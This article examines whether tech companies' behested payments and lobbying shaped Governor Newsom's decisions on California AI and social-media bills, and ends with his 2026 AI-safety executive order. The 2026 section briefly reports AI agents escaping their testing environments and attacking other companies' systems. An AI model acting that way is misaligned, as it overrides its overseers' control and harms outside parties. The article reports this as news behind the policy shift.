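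Newsom wrote that SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He also objected that it did not account for how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks. But he agreed with Wiener, the bill's author, that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he announced a group of experts to advise on new rules. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that agreement hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill would mainly have made developers adopt safety protocols before anything went wrong.

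SB 53 dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers, and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. Two trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic endorsed it days before it passed, according to Gizmodo's *California lawmakers once again challenge Newsom's tech ties with AI bill*. Newsom's stated reasons for signing, given in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), were that the law balanced safety with growth, built on the experts' report, and filled a gap left by the federal government.

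AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said he supported the aim but feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban for minors. Lima-Strong (2025) noted in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that trade groups had made much the same criticism. One of these groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had told Newsom in a coalition letter that the bill's definitions were still vague after amendments (CCIA, 2025).

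That overlap shows that Newsom accepted an argument the industry was making. It doesn't show why he found the argument persuasive.

### What money reporters wrote about

The day after the SB 1047 veto, the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* described his ties to the industry at length. Facebook and Google had together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying on SB 1047 and dozens of other matters in the first half of 2024. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall. Google's founders were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding, and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff is godfather to his oldest child. The article did not mention behested payments, although the same newspaper had reported on his record $226 million in 2021.

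Reporters then looked at the $10.7 million Google spent on lobbying from July to September 2024, when it was fighting SB 1047. CalMatters found that $9.75 million of it went to two groups that ran advertisements against bills to make technology platforms fund journalism. That leaves about $950,000 for everything else, so the total isn't strong evidence of a campaign against SB 1047. Wiener himself said that Google's activity against the bill in the Capitol "was not a tidal wave" and took place more online.

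In July 2025, during the legislative session, the Washington Free Beacon reported on behested payments by the Federated Indians of Graton Rancheria and on Newsom's efforts to block a smaller tribe's rival casino. So at least some reporters were using the filings that summer.

Coverage of the AI bills looked elsewhere:

- In August 2025, with roughly 30 AI bills moving through the legislature, KQED asked whether Newsom would veto most of them to satisfy "Silicon Valley donors".
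- In September, Wolffe, in *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money*, written for The Sacramento Bee, described new super PACs with a combined $200 million to spend on elections. Super PACs are political committees that can raise unlimited sums. She also reported Meta's lobbying for the first half of the year, $219,800.
- The same month, GovTech wrote about late lobbying against SB 53, and the Washington Examiner's *Newsom risks alienating Big Tech and Agriculture ahead of 2028* mentioned "big donors".
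- In December, after Newsom had decided all of that year's bills, CalMatters examined his long friendship with technology leaders and how useful their donations could be to a presidential campaign. It did not discuss behested payments.

KQED could not have used the fire-relief payments, because Newsom had not yet reported them. The Bee published its article after he filed those reports, but they may not have been online. The pandemic payments were available to everyone, though they were four or five years old by then.

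In March 2026, CalMatters analyzed $39 million that AI and cryptocurrency companies spent on California politics in 2025. It listed Meta's behested payments alongside the company's lobbying and campaign spending, all made during what it described as a fight over AI regulation. It did not claim that any payment had changed a decision.

The Center Square's investigation that summer did the most to match donors with their interests, but it listed no AI bills among Facebook's interests. Herbets noted that Facebook was under investigation for its privacy practices in 2020, when it gave more than $26 million for pandemic relief. In 2021, when it gave another $650,000, a federal judge dismissed an antitrust suit that California had joined.

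Neither match is much evidence about Newsom, because California's attorney general, who is elected separately, enforces the privacy law, and the governor has no say in a federal judge's ruling. Facebook's lobbying of his office on housing policy is a better match, because he makes housing policy and the $650,000 was for housing. Even in that case, Herbets did not identify a decision that Facebook obtained.

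### Favors and goodwill

Critics of behested payments mostly don't allege that donors directly trade money for decisions. Richard Briffault, a Columbia law professor, told The Center Square that a payment is "another deposit in the favor bank". He thinks donors are usually buying goodwill, and that exchanges of money for a decision happen only occasionally and can be criminal. He told Herbets that a charitable payment becomes an issue if the governor solicited it and then does something for the donor.

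Sean McMorris of California Common Cause argues that neither side has to mention a favor, since both know the possible consequences of giving or refusing. He also thinks that officials deliberately seek payments from those who need something from the state, and that behested payments let donors keep giving after they reach the limit on campaign contributions.

Newsom's own remarks give the goodwill argument some support. Days before he vetoed SB 1047, he said of such bills that "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive that person is. If so, getting a call with him mattered a lot, and a company that had helped with one of his projects might have gotten one more easily. But Benioff and Google's founders had known Newsom for years and hardly needed a charitable gift to reach him.

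Newsom spokesperson Izzy Gardon told CalMatters that these "transparent and public contributions" do not influence the governor or any state decision. That description fits the fire-relief payments poorly because Newsom reported them months late, although he did so before the FPPC contacted him. Diana Croft-Pelayo, his chief deputy communications director, called behested payments "a lawful, bipartisan tool" for charitable and public work that taxpayers might otherwise have to fund. She did not address conflicts of interest or any particular payment in her statement.

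Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members included Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple, told the Los Angeles Times in 2024 that he did not see Newsom as too close to the industry. He said there had been "plenty of issues" on which technology companies wanted a different decision. O'Boyle has an interest in saying so, and he wasn't talking about behested payments, but his claim is easy to check against Newsom's record.

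### Payments beside decisions

The table shows five decisions where technology groups took a public position. SB 976 concerns social media rather than AI developers, but it affected several of the same companies.

| Bill | Purpose | Decision | Industry's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 976 | Limits "addictive feeds" and notifications for minors | Signed, 2024 | Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed it |
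| SB 1047 | Safety duties for developers of the largest AI models | Vetoed, 29 September 2024 | Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it; Musk supported it |
| SB 53 | Transparency about safety from the most advanced developers | Signed, 29 September 2025 | Chamber of Progress opposed it; Anthropic supported it |
| AB 1064 | Restrictions on companion chatbots for minors | Vetoed, 13 October 2025 | TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed it |
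| SB 243 | Warnings and safety protocols for companion chatbots | Signed, 13 October 2025 | CCIA and Chamber of Progress came to support it; TechNet opposed it |

Apple and Amazon gave a combined $450,000 for fire relief in early 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 and, two weeks later, vetoed AB 1064. Someone could conclude from the veto alone that the money had worked, or from the signing alone that it had failed. Facebook gave far more in 2020, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 976, which Facebook's trade group opposed.

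The signings are weaker evidence of independence than they first appear, because a company might well use its influence to soften a bill and let the governor sign it. A count of signatures and vetoes would not show this. SB 53 was a compromise after the SB 1047 veto, and KQED headlined its report on the signing *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project, which favor stricter rules, withdrew their support for SB 243 because they thought late changes had weakened it. Lima-Strong reported that Newsom's office had been consulted on the last amendments. CCIA and Chamber of Progress then embraced the bill as the milder alternative to AB 1064.

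Still, the industry did not get everything it wanted. In September 2025, the trade group NetChoice asked Newsom to veto five bills (Lilly, 2025, *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*). He vetoed AB 1064 but signed at least two of the others, one on age verification and one requiring warning labels on social media.

The timing of a payment can't show whether it influenced a decision. Large companies nearly always have business with the state, as Briffault pointed out. Almost any payment by Amazon or Meta will therefore fall close to some decision that affects the company, whether or not the two are connected.

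The other problem is that Newsom's friendliness toward the industry could explain both the payments and the vetoes. A governor with many friends in technology can easily ask their companies for help in an emergency, and he may also be wary of regulating them for unrelated reasons. Newsom has admired the industry since he was mayor of San Francisco, and the state budget depends heavily on its profits. Companies also threatened to leave California over AI rules in 2025, and activists thought the threats had worked, according to *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025). Any of these could have led Newsom to veto AB 1064 even if companies had made no behested payments.

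McMorris told CalMatters that wealthy interests are still buying some influence "even when they lose". That may be true, but the claim is very hard to test because a signature and a veto would both be consistent with it. A message linking a request for money to a bill, or a change in Newsom's position soon after a payment, would be more useful evidence.

### Newsom's change of position in 2026

Newsom changed his position on AI safety, but no known payment explains the change. On 18 September 2026, his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed state agencies to recommend changes to the law within two months. They were to consider a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and independent checks inside AI companies, both of which resemble parts of SB 1047. The order itself imposed no safety duties on companies.

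*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the agencies' recommendations, which go further than the bill Newsom vetoed. They would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Making them law would require a special session, which Newsom raised as a possibility in September, or action under his successor.

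Events explain Newsom's order more convincingly than money does. The Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their testing environments and attacked other companies' systems. Public alarm was growing, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and outside monitoring. Both companies said they would commit to such monitoring. Because some industry leaders were asking for part of what Newsom ordered, the order is poor evidence that he was defying the industry.

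In February 2026, labor leaders told Newsom that his decisions on AI would affect their support if he ran for president. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* that by 30 September he had signed some of the eight bills they wanted, including one that limits firing workers with AI. He had vetoed an earlier version of that bill the year before. The sequence fits the theory that the unions' pressure worked, but public opinion about AI was shifting over the same months, which weakens this theory as it does the case against the technology companies.

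### Meta's payments and its other spending

Meta spent nearly $30 million to influence California politics in 2025. CalMatters counted $20 million for a political committee that supports candidates who favor fewer AI rules, and at least $4.6 million for lobbying. The $1,245,000 in behested payments equals about 4% of the $30 million, and Newsom requested only some of those payments.

In 2020, Facebook gave $26.9 million at Newsom's request, about 17 times what it spent lobbying the state over the two-year session. By the time AI bills were reaching his desk, most of the company's political money was going through other channels, so a reporter with limited time in September 2025 had good reason to start with the super PACs.

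But dollar totals may understate what a behested payment is worth to the donor. Meta's $20 million committee was set up to help elect candidates, and Newsom could not run for governor again. A behested payment, however, helps a cause that he or his staff have backed. If donors are buying goodwill, as Briffault believes, $50,000 for a governor's favorite project could earn more of it than a much larger sum spent on advertisements.
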